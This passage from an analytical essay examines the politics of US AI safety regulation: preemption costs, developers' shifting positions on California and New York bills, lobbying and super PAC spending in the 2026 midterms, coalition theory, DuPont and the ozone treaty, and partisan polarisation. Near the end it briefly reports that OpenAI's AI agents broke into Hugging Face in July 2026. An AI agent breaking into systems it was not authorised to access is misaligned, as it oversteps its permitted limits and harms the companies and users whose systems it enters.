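A company that sells nationwide may prefer a fairly strict federal law to several lenient state laws. How much it gains depends on how different the state laws are. If *c*ᵢ is the cost of complying with state *i*'s rule alone, the total cost will usually satisfy

largest *c*ᵢ ≤ total cost ≤ sum of all *c*ᵢ.

Suppose ten states each adopt a rule that costs a company $10 million to follow. If every state requires its own safety plan and audit, the company pays $100 million, and replacing the state rules with a single federal rule that costs $30 million would save it $70 million. If one plan and one audit satisfy all ten states, the company pays only $10 million, and the same federal rule would cost it $20 million more. So when states copy one another's rules, companies have less reason to accept a demanding federal law in exchange for preemption.

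The calculation also explains why companies prefer a federal ceiling to a floor, which saves them little if many states remain stricter.

The CCIA tries to quantify the public's share of the gain from preemption, estimating that it would save the federal government $600 billion. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is added tax revenue, which the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. If they slowed it half as much as he assumes, the total would fall to roughly $320 billion. If they made customers trust AI more, part of the gain could become a loss.

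The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. State AI laws cover subjects from deepfakes to health insurance, and only a few impose safety duties on frontier developers. Even if the $600 billion figure were correct, it would be a poor measure of what those duties cost. The figure is more clearly useful in politics. Olson's theory predicts that taxpayers will mostly ignore preemption, but a large saving for the Treasury gives their representatives a reason to care about it.

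### What the companies have asked for

The leading developers have disagreed with one another about particular bills, and several have changed their positions.

OpenAI's record is the least consistent. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately argued to European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, a label that would have brought stricter duties. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to SB 1047's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

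Anthropic first offered to support SB 1047 if legislators removed, among other things, the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. In June 2025 he argued in the *New York Times* that a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency law instead.

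The table summarises these and other positions. SB 53 is the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans, and RAISE is New York's law on the same subject.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 and RAISE (2025) | State moratorium and federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU schemes instead; supported RAISE once the governor signed it | Asked for preemption and voluntary federal testing in 2025; called for mandatory national rules in September 2026 |
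| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed SB 53; supported RAISE once the governor signed it | Opposed the moratorium; wants a federal transparency law |
| Google | Opposed | Belongs to trade groups that opposed SB 53 | Asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models |
| Meta | Opposed, citing the effect on open models | Called SB 53 a positive step | Its lobbyists supported the moratorium, according to the *Financial Times* |
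| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Praised SB 53's treatment of start-ups but objected to states regulating development | Supports preemption |
| Trade groups such as TechNet and CCIA | Opposed | Opposed SB 53 | Want one national standard |

Costs explain much of this pattern. SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers, and Meta had a particular reason to worry because it published models that anyone could modify. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow safety plans, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had already promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024. By the time New York's governor signed RAISE, a developer that complied with California's law had little more to do.

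OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules, which Reuters reported in September 2026, is harder to interpret. The change could reflect OpenAI's economic interests, since several states already had binding laws by then, and a national law would have added less to its costs than in 2024 and might have replaced the state laws. It could also be a response to the serious safety incidents OpenAI had with its own models that summer.

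### Lobbying and election spending

Companies must report to Congress how much they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI's total rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. These totals cover every subject from copyright to chip exports, so they don't show how much the companies spent on safety rules.

Election spending is easier to connect to the dispute because donors set up committees specifically to fight over AI regulation. Most of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" (Fortune, 2025). Its strategist later told Fox News that it wanted candidates who saw the need for a national framework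 (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules.

Publicly claimed fundraising totals were often larger than the official figures. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). The main committee's filing, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows $50.3 million. Half of this came from Andreessen Horowitz, and almost all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The larger figure includes affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to file such reports, so outsiders can't check it.

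Public First's figures have a similar gap. The group says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, but Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), which use official filings up to December 1, list $18.5 million for its Democratic arm and $7.9 million for its Republican arm. Those figures cover only spending for or against federal candidates. They exclude, for example, the $3 million that Public First gave to a committee supporting Wiener, reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

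Both networks concentrated on primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records, found that the networks spent $50.7 million on these races, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had sponsored RAISE. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which covers Leading the Future's Democratic arm, lists $8.2 million spent against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost.

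In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* appeared. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First supported won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

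In races where the outcome was in doubt, candidates backed by industry money often lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) judged that industry groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories. But national opinion had also moved against both Republicans and data centers, so even these defeats are weak evidence of what the spending achieved.

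A winning candidate may also disagree with the donor. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Such politicians may still listen to their donors, which is most useful to donors who want to stop or weaken a bill.

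The Bores race also drew money to the network for stricter rules. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $20 million in ten days at the end of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By its own figures, the network spent more on the election than Leading the Future, which spent at least $54 million.

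This does not fit the simplest version of Olson's theory, in which the side with diffuse benefits should hardly be able to organise. Public First overcame this problem by relying on a few very committed donors, several of whom had become rich from AI. It is harder to tell whether they gave out of conviction or self-interest.

### Influence through expertise

Companies can also influence a rule by shaping what officials know. Regulatory capture occurs when a policy process ends up serving the industry instead of the public. "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned academic capture, for instance when researchers depend on companies for funding,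 and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities. Andreessen, by contrast, worries that large companies will obtain burdensome rules to exclude competitors. The interviews are evidence of what 17 well-informed people suspect, but they can't establish how often capture happens or how much it changes a law.

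Written consultations provide stronger evidence, though not about AI. Jason and Susan Yackee studied over 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, while other commenters had no such influence. Businesses may have gained some of this influence through persuasion, by sending better technical information. Officials who write AI rules face the same difficulty, because the companies with the most to lose from a rule often know the most about whether it would work.

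### Telling interest from belief

A company's position on a safety rule is better evidence of what it believes when the position hurts its business than when it helps it. But the position is good evidence only if a purely self-interested company would have been unlikely to take it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company sincerely worries about AI risk, and that a sincere company would have an 80 percent chance of endorsing a certain bill. If a selfish company would have a 60 percent chance of endorsing it, because the bill hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company, then by Bayes' rule an endorsement raises the observer's estimate to only 57 percent. If a selfish company would have a 10 percent chance of endorsing it, the estimate rises to 89 percent.

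Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 falls somewhere between these cases. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to obtain regulation that would hurt start-ups. This accusation doesn't fit the law well, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic could still have gained an advantage over large competitors that did less safety work. It also said that the law would formalise practices it already followed, so it would have to change little to comply.

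Elon Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have covered models built by his company, xAI, and he called the decision a tough one. His motive is hard to determine, because he had warned about AI for a decade, but xAI was also competing with larger companies that opposed the bill.

Disagreement inside a company can be more informative, because employees often own shares and so usually have the same financial interest as their employer. When they support a rule that the employer opposes, as some did in open letters, money is an unlikely explanation. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly over the Bores race. The objections show that many employees disagreed with the group's methods, but they don't show which rules those employees wanted instead.

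Donations show the same pattern. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $250,000 from an employee of Google DeepMind, and the network's Democratic arm received $50,000 from someone at Meta. Both donors supported a campaign for stricter rules than their employers had generally wanted. Gifts from Anthropic's staff are more ambiguous because their personal positions coincide with the company's. Amodei and four employees gave at least $3.1 million of the $4.9 million this committee had raised by the end of September.

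Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to the network's nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for other work can free up money for campaigns.

Another way to judge a company's motives is to see whether its position changes when its costs change but the evidence does not. If a company drops its objection as soon as legislators exempt it, concern about public harm probably wasn't its main reason for objecting. But legislators usually change several things at once. SB 53 was cheaper for developers than SB 1047 and also differed in other ways, so a company could honestly oppose SB 1047 and accept SB 53.

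Even a perfect match between employers' interests and employees' opinions would not prove that the interests shaped the opinions, because people with strong beliefs choose where to work. Jan Leike led a safety team at OpenAI until May 2024, when he resigned and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic. According to Transformer's lists, he gave $600,000 to three committees in the Public First network. He had expressed his worries before he worked at Anthropic, although an observer who knew only his employer and his donations might conclude that he was protecting its business. Amodei and several colleagues had similarly left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

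Beliefs can explain who joins an AI company, but investors limit how far the company can act on those beliefs. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars for computing power, and its investors expect a return. Its founders may have chosen the company for its principles, but if they supported a rule that seriously threatened its income, they might lose their funding to a less scrupulous competitor. The best evidence on whether jobs change people's beliefs would be records of their opinions before and after they changed employers. Nobody seems to have collected such records systematically for AI.

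### DuPont and the ozone agreement of 1987

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good test of these theories because the American company DuPont changed sides and historians have access to much of the record. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply of CFCs.

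DuPont opposed restrictions on CFCs for years, though it promised in the 1970s to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were harmful. It also looked for substitutes but cut back this research around 1980, when new US regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them voluntarily.

Pressure to limit CFCs then grew. An environmental group sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had to decide whether to regulate them. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica every spring, and soon afterwards an international assessment projected that continued growth in CFC use would damage the ozone layer elsewhere. In September 1986 an American industry alliance, followed by DuPont, announced support for international limits on the growth of CFC use. A year later, governments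 agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s.

DuPont's interests can explain much of this. It feared that the United States would act alone in restricting CFCs, leaving foreign competitors free to sell them. An international rule would remove that disadvantage and create a market for expensive substitutes, which DuPont could hope to dominate because it had strong research laboratories. CFCs accounted for only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could survive losing them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in "There's Money in the Air" (1997) that DuPont's regulatory strategy followed from such commercial considerations.

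Historians who emphasise science and diplomacy also have good evidence. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, gives a large role in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) to scientists and to governments willing to act before they had proof. His position gave him unusual access and perhaps a reason to value diplomacy highly. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), stresses the authority of the international scientific assessments and doubts that DuPont had the secret lead in substitutes that European negotiators suspected at the time.

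The timing of DuPont's next decision helps to separate the effect of new evidence from that of economic interest. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify a complete end to CFC production. On March 15, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over heavily populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. The cost of substitutes can hardly have changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence probably prompted the decision. But the treaty had already reduced the future value of the CFC business and made substitutes more attractive, so DuPont had much less to lose by accepting the evidence.

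The reason for DuPont's 1986 decision is less clear, because the scientific assessment and the threat of US regulation came at the same time. DuPont acted before scientists had the strongest evidence, which showed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss. The threat of regulation may have mattered more at that stage, though the company cited the new projections.

DuPont could replace a small and doubtful product with a more expensive one, which the treaty forced customers to buy. By contrast, a strict limit on frontier models would restrict the main product of OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither has a substitute to sell. Audits and safety plans threaten much less of their income, and a developer that already does this work may gain if its competitors have to start doing it too.

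## How coalitions and political parties take sides

Economic interests explain the positions of companies better than those of researchers, campaigners and legislators, whose incomes rarely depend on one safety rule. These people still take opposing sides, often for years. Political scientists have tried to explain why by studying the beliefs that allies share, what people say in public and how legislators vote.

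### Beliefs that hold a coalition together

In the 1980s, Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the Advocacy Coalition Framework to explain how policy on a subject changes over a decade or more. They studied policy subsystems, meaning the people who regularly try to influence policy on one topic in one territory. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain in *The advocacy coalition framework* that earlier scholars had concentrated on legislative committees, agencies and interest groups. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith added scientists, consultants and journalists, so a subsystem for AI policy includes both a researcher who testifies about AI risk and the senator who questions her.

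An advocacy coalition is a group of these people who share important beliefs and coordinate what they do. Some members draw up joint plans, while others just adjust their own plans to a common goal. The framework divides their beliefs into three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are basic values and views of the world, such as how far people should trust markets.
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, for example that a government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model.
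- Secondary beliefs concern the means, such as whether developers should report incidents within 15 or 30 days.

The political scientist Paul Cairney, quoted in the glossary entry *deep core beliefs*, compares changing these beliefs to a religious conversion. Policy core beliefs also change slowly, because people filter what they hear through them and tend to discount evidence against them. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith therefore expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting any weakness in their policy core. For instance, a campaigner for licensing might accept a higher computing threshold long before accepting that developers should regulate themselves.

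They also expected the same allies and opponents to face each other for about a decade in any major controversy. The evidence is mixed, since researchers have found both stable coalitions and members who defected. Most subsystems they have studied contain one to five coalitions, and sometimes one dominates for a long time.

Olson argued that people seldom organise when each has little at stake. Shared beliefs can partly overcome this problem, because allies who already want the same thing spend less effort negotiating with each other. This may have helped the network for stricter AI rules, whose donors could agree on a goal without agreeing on every bill.

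Beliefs can also limit what a coalition's leaders are free to offer. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that leaders of groups promoting a cause would have less freedom in what they say than leaders of groups seeking material benefits. If so, a trade association could drop a principle when its members profit from the deal, while a safety campaign might lose its supporters if it dropped one.

### The devil shift

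*The Devil Shift* (Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin, 1987) named the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Weible and Nohrstedt trace it to people remembering losses better than gains. If each side mostly recalls the fights it lost, both can believe that the other usually wins. People with stronger views may be more prone to the devil shift. In the conflict over Stuttgart 21, a German railway project, those with the most radical beliefs about the project misperceived their opponents the most.

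The devil shift helps allies to organise, because a frightening opponent makes doing nothing seem dangerous. It also makes compromise harder, since an offer from someone who seems malicious looks like a trap. Nobody appears to have measured the devil shift in the AI debate, but the conditions favour it. Both networks that fought over AI in the 2026 elections claimed more money than their main committees' filings showed, so anyone who believed an opponent's press release would have overestimated its resources.

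To detect a devil shift, a researcher has to compare what each side thinks of its opponents with what those opponents actually do and want. An accusation of bad faith is not enough evidence by itself, because opponents are sometimes powerful or insincere.

### Learning from opponents

People in a coalition sometimes learn from the other side. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith defined learning as a lasting change in thought or intentions that comes from experience, and they thought four conditions affect how often it happens between opponents.

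Learning between opponents should be most common when conflict is moderate. If there is very little conflict, they are busy with something else, and if there is too much, they concentrate on defending themselves. Opponents also learn more in a forum that has professional norms and enough prestige to make experts from both sides attend, and they learn more about questions with accepted data and theory. Some individuals learn more readily than others, perhaps because they hold moderate beliefs or know people on the other side.

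For AI, these conditions suggest that opponents should find it easier to agree on whether a model can write malicious software, which they can test, than on whether superintelligence would escape control. The eight-week collaboration on AI risk fits this pattern. Its participants had time, moderators and a professional setting, but they disagreed about a catastrophe that no experiment can reproduce, and their forecasts barely moved.

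Weible and Nohrstedt say learning is the part of the framework that most needs further work. A review of earlier applications found that learning within a coalition tends to reinforce its members' existing beliefs, while results on learning between coalitions were mixed. In one case, opponents changed policy core beliefs, which the theory doesn't predict.

Even if new information converts neither coalition, it can still change a law by persuading a policy broker. Brokers care mainly about keeping conflict within acceptable limits and finding a reasonable solution. They might be officials, legislators or scientists, and researchers can identify them only by what they do. For example, a committee chair with no fixed view of AI could read test results that both coalitions had explained away, conclude that audits are worthwhile and write a bill that each side can tolerate.

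### Mapping who agrees with whom

Discourse network analysis, a method associated with the social scientist Philip Leifeld, uses public statements to find out who agrees with whom. A researcher reads testimony or news articles and records who spoke, which claim they addressed and whether they accepted it. Here is a made-up example with four speakers and three claims:

| | Federal law should override state AI laws | Developers should undergo outside audits | People could lose control of AI |
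|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade association | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Safety group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civil rights group | No | Yes | Not mentioned |

For each pair of speakers, the researcher counts the claims they agree on and the claims they disagree on. The safety group and the civil rights group agree twice and never disagree. Speakers who talk a lot have more chances to agree with everybody, so the researcher divides each count by the average number of claims the two speakers addressed. The safety group addressed three and the civil rights group two, which gives a link of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The safety group and the trade association disagree twice, so their link is −0.8. The developer and the trade association agree once and disagree once, so their link is 0.

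On these three claims, the developer sits between the camps and agrees with the safety group more often than not. If the debate were only about preemption, the four speakers would split into two opposing pairs without anyone changing their mind, so the camps depend partly on which question is under discussion. The method also records only what people say, so it can't show whether they believe it or whether those who agree work together.

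In a new policy area, people may not yet be discussing the same questions. This was true of Germany's AI debate between November 2017 and November 2019, judging by 1,035 statements from two newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation. Technology, business and education were prominent problems in all three settings, but the solutions differed more. Members of parliament most often linked these problems to investment and education, while the newspapers gave more space to regulation and to what companies could do without the state. Regulation became more prominent in both parliament and the newspapers in the second year, after the government adopted a national AI strategy.

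People who start discussing the same solution may still disagree about it. Opponents can form clear camps only once there is a specific proposal to support or oppose, so a lack of conflict early in a new field may be weak evidence of agreement.

### What state legislators thought in 2021 and 2022

US state legislators went through a similar early period. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied it with a survey and case studies of laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In December 2021 they emailed the survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded (about 2 percent).

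The parties were close on general questions. Ninety-six percent of respondents supported careful management of AI. Sixty-five percent said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on questions about the role of government or particular uses of AI.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
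| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefers formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Most of the other Republicans (53 percent) preferred that governments oversee AI without formally regulating it, and 8 percent preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's AI expertise, which a regulator would need to check a developer's safety plan.

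The proposal closest to a frontier safety rule was a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Only 45 percent of respondents supported it, though it was the second most popular kind of law, and support didn't differ significantly between the parties. Many legislators who wanted regulation to start soon evidently wanted something lighter or different.

The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so by a standard calculation a gap of less than roughly 18 points could easily be due to chance. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is larger than that, but the apparent agreement on starting now could hide a sizable difference between the parties. People who answer an email about AI policy may also care more about it than their colleagues, and nobody replied from California or Texas.

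Jacobson and colleagues also looked for a few underlying attitudes that could explain the answers to 12 of the questions. The most important one ranged from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and support for regulation. It accounted for 54 percent of the variation and had little to do with party. A second, which was related to party, accounted for 21 percent. Whether a legislator was a Democrat or a Republican was therefore a fairly weak predictor of their general attitude to AI in early 2022.

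### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four features of a proposal can make legislators divide by party or help them avoid doing so: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to. They traced these features through four cases covering five enacted laws.

Idaho's HB 118, passed in 2019, dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill originally required proof that such tools were free of bias, and its supporters told a House committee that the tools could discriminate by race. One Republican member denied that there was such bias. A representative of defence lawyers objected that the real injustice was the existing system, in which defendants pay for their release, and that problems with algorithms were speculative.

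The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then shifted to a different problem, that nobody could tell how the software weighed each factor. "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box," he told the committee. The bill narrowly made it out of committee. Legislators removed the requirement to prove that the tools were free from bias, but kept public access to the documents behind them, with no exception for trade secrets. Both chambers then passed the bill with bipartisan support.

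The arguments about bias apparently persuaded few opponents. Chaney succeeded by finding a reason they already accepted. He also had help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail payments and played a central part in drafting the bill. Those companies earn less if courts use software to release more people without bail. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill with the story of a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid programme, which interested some sceptical legislators. This resembles Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, and shows that an established industry can bring Republicans towards regulation when a new technology threatens its business.

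In Illinois, the response to rules on AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law required employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess their video interviews. It met no serious resistance, and local business groups registered their support. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment for employers that relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. These employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants, interviewees and hires to the state. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment, arguing that reporting some basic data would be a minimal burden and describing it as "dipping our toe in the water".

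The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but some legislators thought even reporting would burden small businesses too much. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart, and only the second won notable Republican support. In 2021 the state required insurers to test whether their use of AI discriminated against protected groups. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 the state restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, arguably a stronger measure. Six academics supported that bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and the police chiefs' association favoured a pause on new purchases. Several Republicans who had fought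 the insurance bill voted for this one.

The two bills differed in almost everything, including the problem they addressed, the witnesses and whether the rules applied to businesses or to the state, so the comparison is suggestive but can't show which difference won the Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, so they could not observe a trigger that made a bill fail.

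### Subsystem shopping and pseudo-consensus

Because AI affects many policy areas, supporters of a bill have some choice about which one to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for looking for the existing policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. It differs from venue shopping, in which people choose a friendly committee, court or agency. Colorado's bill covered schools as well as policing, and a bill about policing alone might have revived old arguments about crime. In Idaho, supporters presented the bill as being about the state's use of technology rather than criminal justice.

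Someone who wants audits of frontier models could present them as a matter of national security, a matter of consumer protection or a new issue. Each choice would bring different allies and opponents. Consumer protection would attract privacy groups, for example, but state legislators have tended to divide by party on it.

The Illinois case illustrates a second problem, which Jacobson and colleagues call pseudo-consensus. Democrats may have accepted notification as a first step towards stronger rules, while Republicans may have accepted it because it was cheap and implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring. One Democrat worried at the time that notification would give employers cover without preventing discrimination. Both parties could vote for the first law only because it left open whether stronger rules would follow.

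Published safety plans could turn out the same way. A legislator who thinks they are all the regulation needed and one who sees them as a step toward licensing can vote for the same bill, but they will probably disagree when someone proposes an audit with penalties. Their agreement still has some value, because the plans give both sides new information in the meantime.

### Party divisions since 2025

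The survey is too old to describe the parties now. Jacobson and colleagues themselves think the period of easy cooperation has been ending, as AI companies lobby more effectively and legislators turn to stronger tools. They cite Vice President JD Vance, who told a 2025 summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety", and other research that found growing party divisions in public opinion.

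Polls from 2025 nevertheless suggest that voters in both parties were worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that year, large majorities of both parties wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The 2026 survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* likewise found no clear effect of ideology on support for regulation. These questions are closer to asking about "careful management" than about a specific bill, so they may exaggerate how much voters would agree on licensing or preemption.

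According to Jacobson and colleagues, Parinandi and colleagues (2024) found that the party and ideology of individual legislators mattered increasingly in state AI policy. But one-party control of a state's government did not seem to explain which states adopted AI laws. Economic conditions such as unemployment and inflation were more informative.

Preemption also divides each party. Among Republicans, the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, which a Republican had written, and Byron Donalds endorsed state regulation. Leading Republicans had promoted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Among Democrats, Lori Trahan sponsored a House bill that would have restricted the states, while Alex Bores and Scott Wiener had built their reputations on state laws. A Republican governor who wants to protect state powers may therefore have more in common with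 a Democratic state senator than with a Republican president.

If party leaders settled on opposing positions, many voters would probably follow. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare policy. When the students learned which party supported it, they tended to side with their own party whatever the policy contained, and they believed they had judged it on its merits.

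Arguments can still persuade people whose party leader takes the opposite side. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave more than 4,500 Americans persuasive messages on 24 policy issues, sometimes along with the opposing position of Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leaders' positions often moved their supporters more than the messages did, but the messages were about as persuasive with the leader's position as without it. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information. The experiments did not focus on frontier AI, where leaders' positions might have a stronger effect because most people know less about the subject.

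### What climate policy suggests

Climate change is a warning for anyone who hopes that AI safety will stay bipartisan. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, distinguish two explanations for the division between American political elites over climate. On the intrinsic view, beliefs about climate have become part of people's identity, and the parties have moved steadily apart. On the instrumental view, politicians emphasise their differences only when they can gain from it, so visible polarisation rises and falls.

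To compare these explanations, Leifeld and Fisher applied discourse network analysis to 1,150 congressional testimonies and 5,256 newspaper articles from Florida, Nevada, North Carolina and Ohio, mostly from 2013 to early 2017. Coders recorded whether each speaker accepted or rejected nine beliefs about climate science, economics and policy. For each week, a computer then searched for the division into two equal camps with the highest polarisation score, which measured how close the network came to a perfect split, where everyone agrees with their own camp and disagrees with the other. The four speakers in the earlier example would form such a split if they discussed only preemption.

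Polarisation in Congress peaked between May and September 2015, when witnesses were arguing about President Obama's Clean Power Plan to cut emissions from power stations. A smaller peak came in February 2015, when Congress approved the Keystone XL oil pipeline. By the summer of 2016, during a presidential campaign, polarisation was low again. It was also low when international scientific reports came out, when a devastating typhoon hit the Philippines and when a severe cold wave hit the United States.

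Leifeld and Fisher conclude that events polarise elites mainly when one party can blame the other for them. Polarisation in the state newspapers mostly fits this pattern. In Ohio, it was highest when the federal government announced the Clean Power Plan and the state froze its own renewable energy standards. But polarisation there also coincided with two international scientific reports, and in North Carolina it followed a toxic coal ash spill, an accident that later became a political issue.

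The method has limits that matter for this conclusion. Each weekly score for Congress used 50 weeks of testimony, so one busy month could raise the curve for almost a year, which makes it hard to match a peak to a single event. Leifeld and Fisher made those matches by eye. Their score also rises when more people take part. They defend this by arguing that mobilisation is part of polarisation, but it means that a peak can partly reflect higher participation.

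Above all, they measured what people said. Politicians could have held increasingly opposed beliefs throughout and voiced them only when it was useful. Surveys of American voters show that the gap on climate widened over almost 50 years, so one explanation may be right about private opinion and the other about public debate.

In *Polarizing Climate Politics in America*, Fisher, Galli Robertson and colleagues (2018) used hearings and interviews and found high polarisation over the type of policy instrument and the role of the federal government. Earlier work on Congress had found some convergence on climate science but continued division over economics and policy instruments. Similarly, legislators who come to agree that frontier models are dangerous could keep fighting over licensing and preemption.

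If AI follows the intrinsic pattern, the gap between Republicans and Democrats should widen steadily, even in quiet periods, and spread from policy to factual questions, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. An accident would then widen the gap further, because each side would interpret it through its partisan identity. If AI follows the instrumental pattern, the parties should divide sharply over a particular bill or executive order, then draw closer when attention moves elsewhere, leaving later opportunities for a deal.

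The evidence so far fits the instrumental pattern somewhat better, since voters in both parties share similar worries and the sharpest disputes concern specific proposals. But a few years are too short to rule out a slow trend toward partisan division, and climate policy also had bipartisan supporters in its early years. Much may depend on whom people blame for the first serious accident. The parties might respond together to a failure at one company, but if the accident followed a president's decision to block a safety rule, the other party would have a reason to campaign on it.

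## Whether new evidence and accidents bring positions closer

A stalemate over AI risk might break if experts publish an assessment that gives everyone the same facts, or if something goes wrong in public. In February 2026, an international group of researchers published the second edition of a report that governments had asked for. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

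### How researchers write the International AI Safety Report

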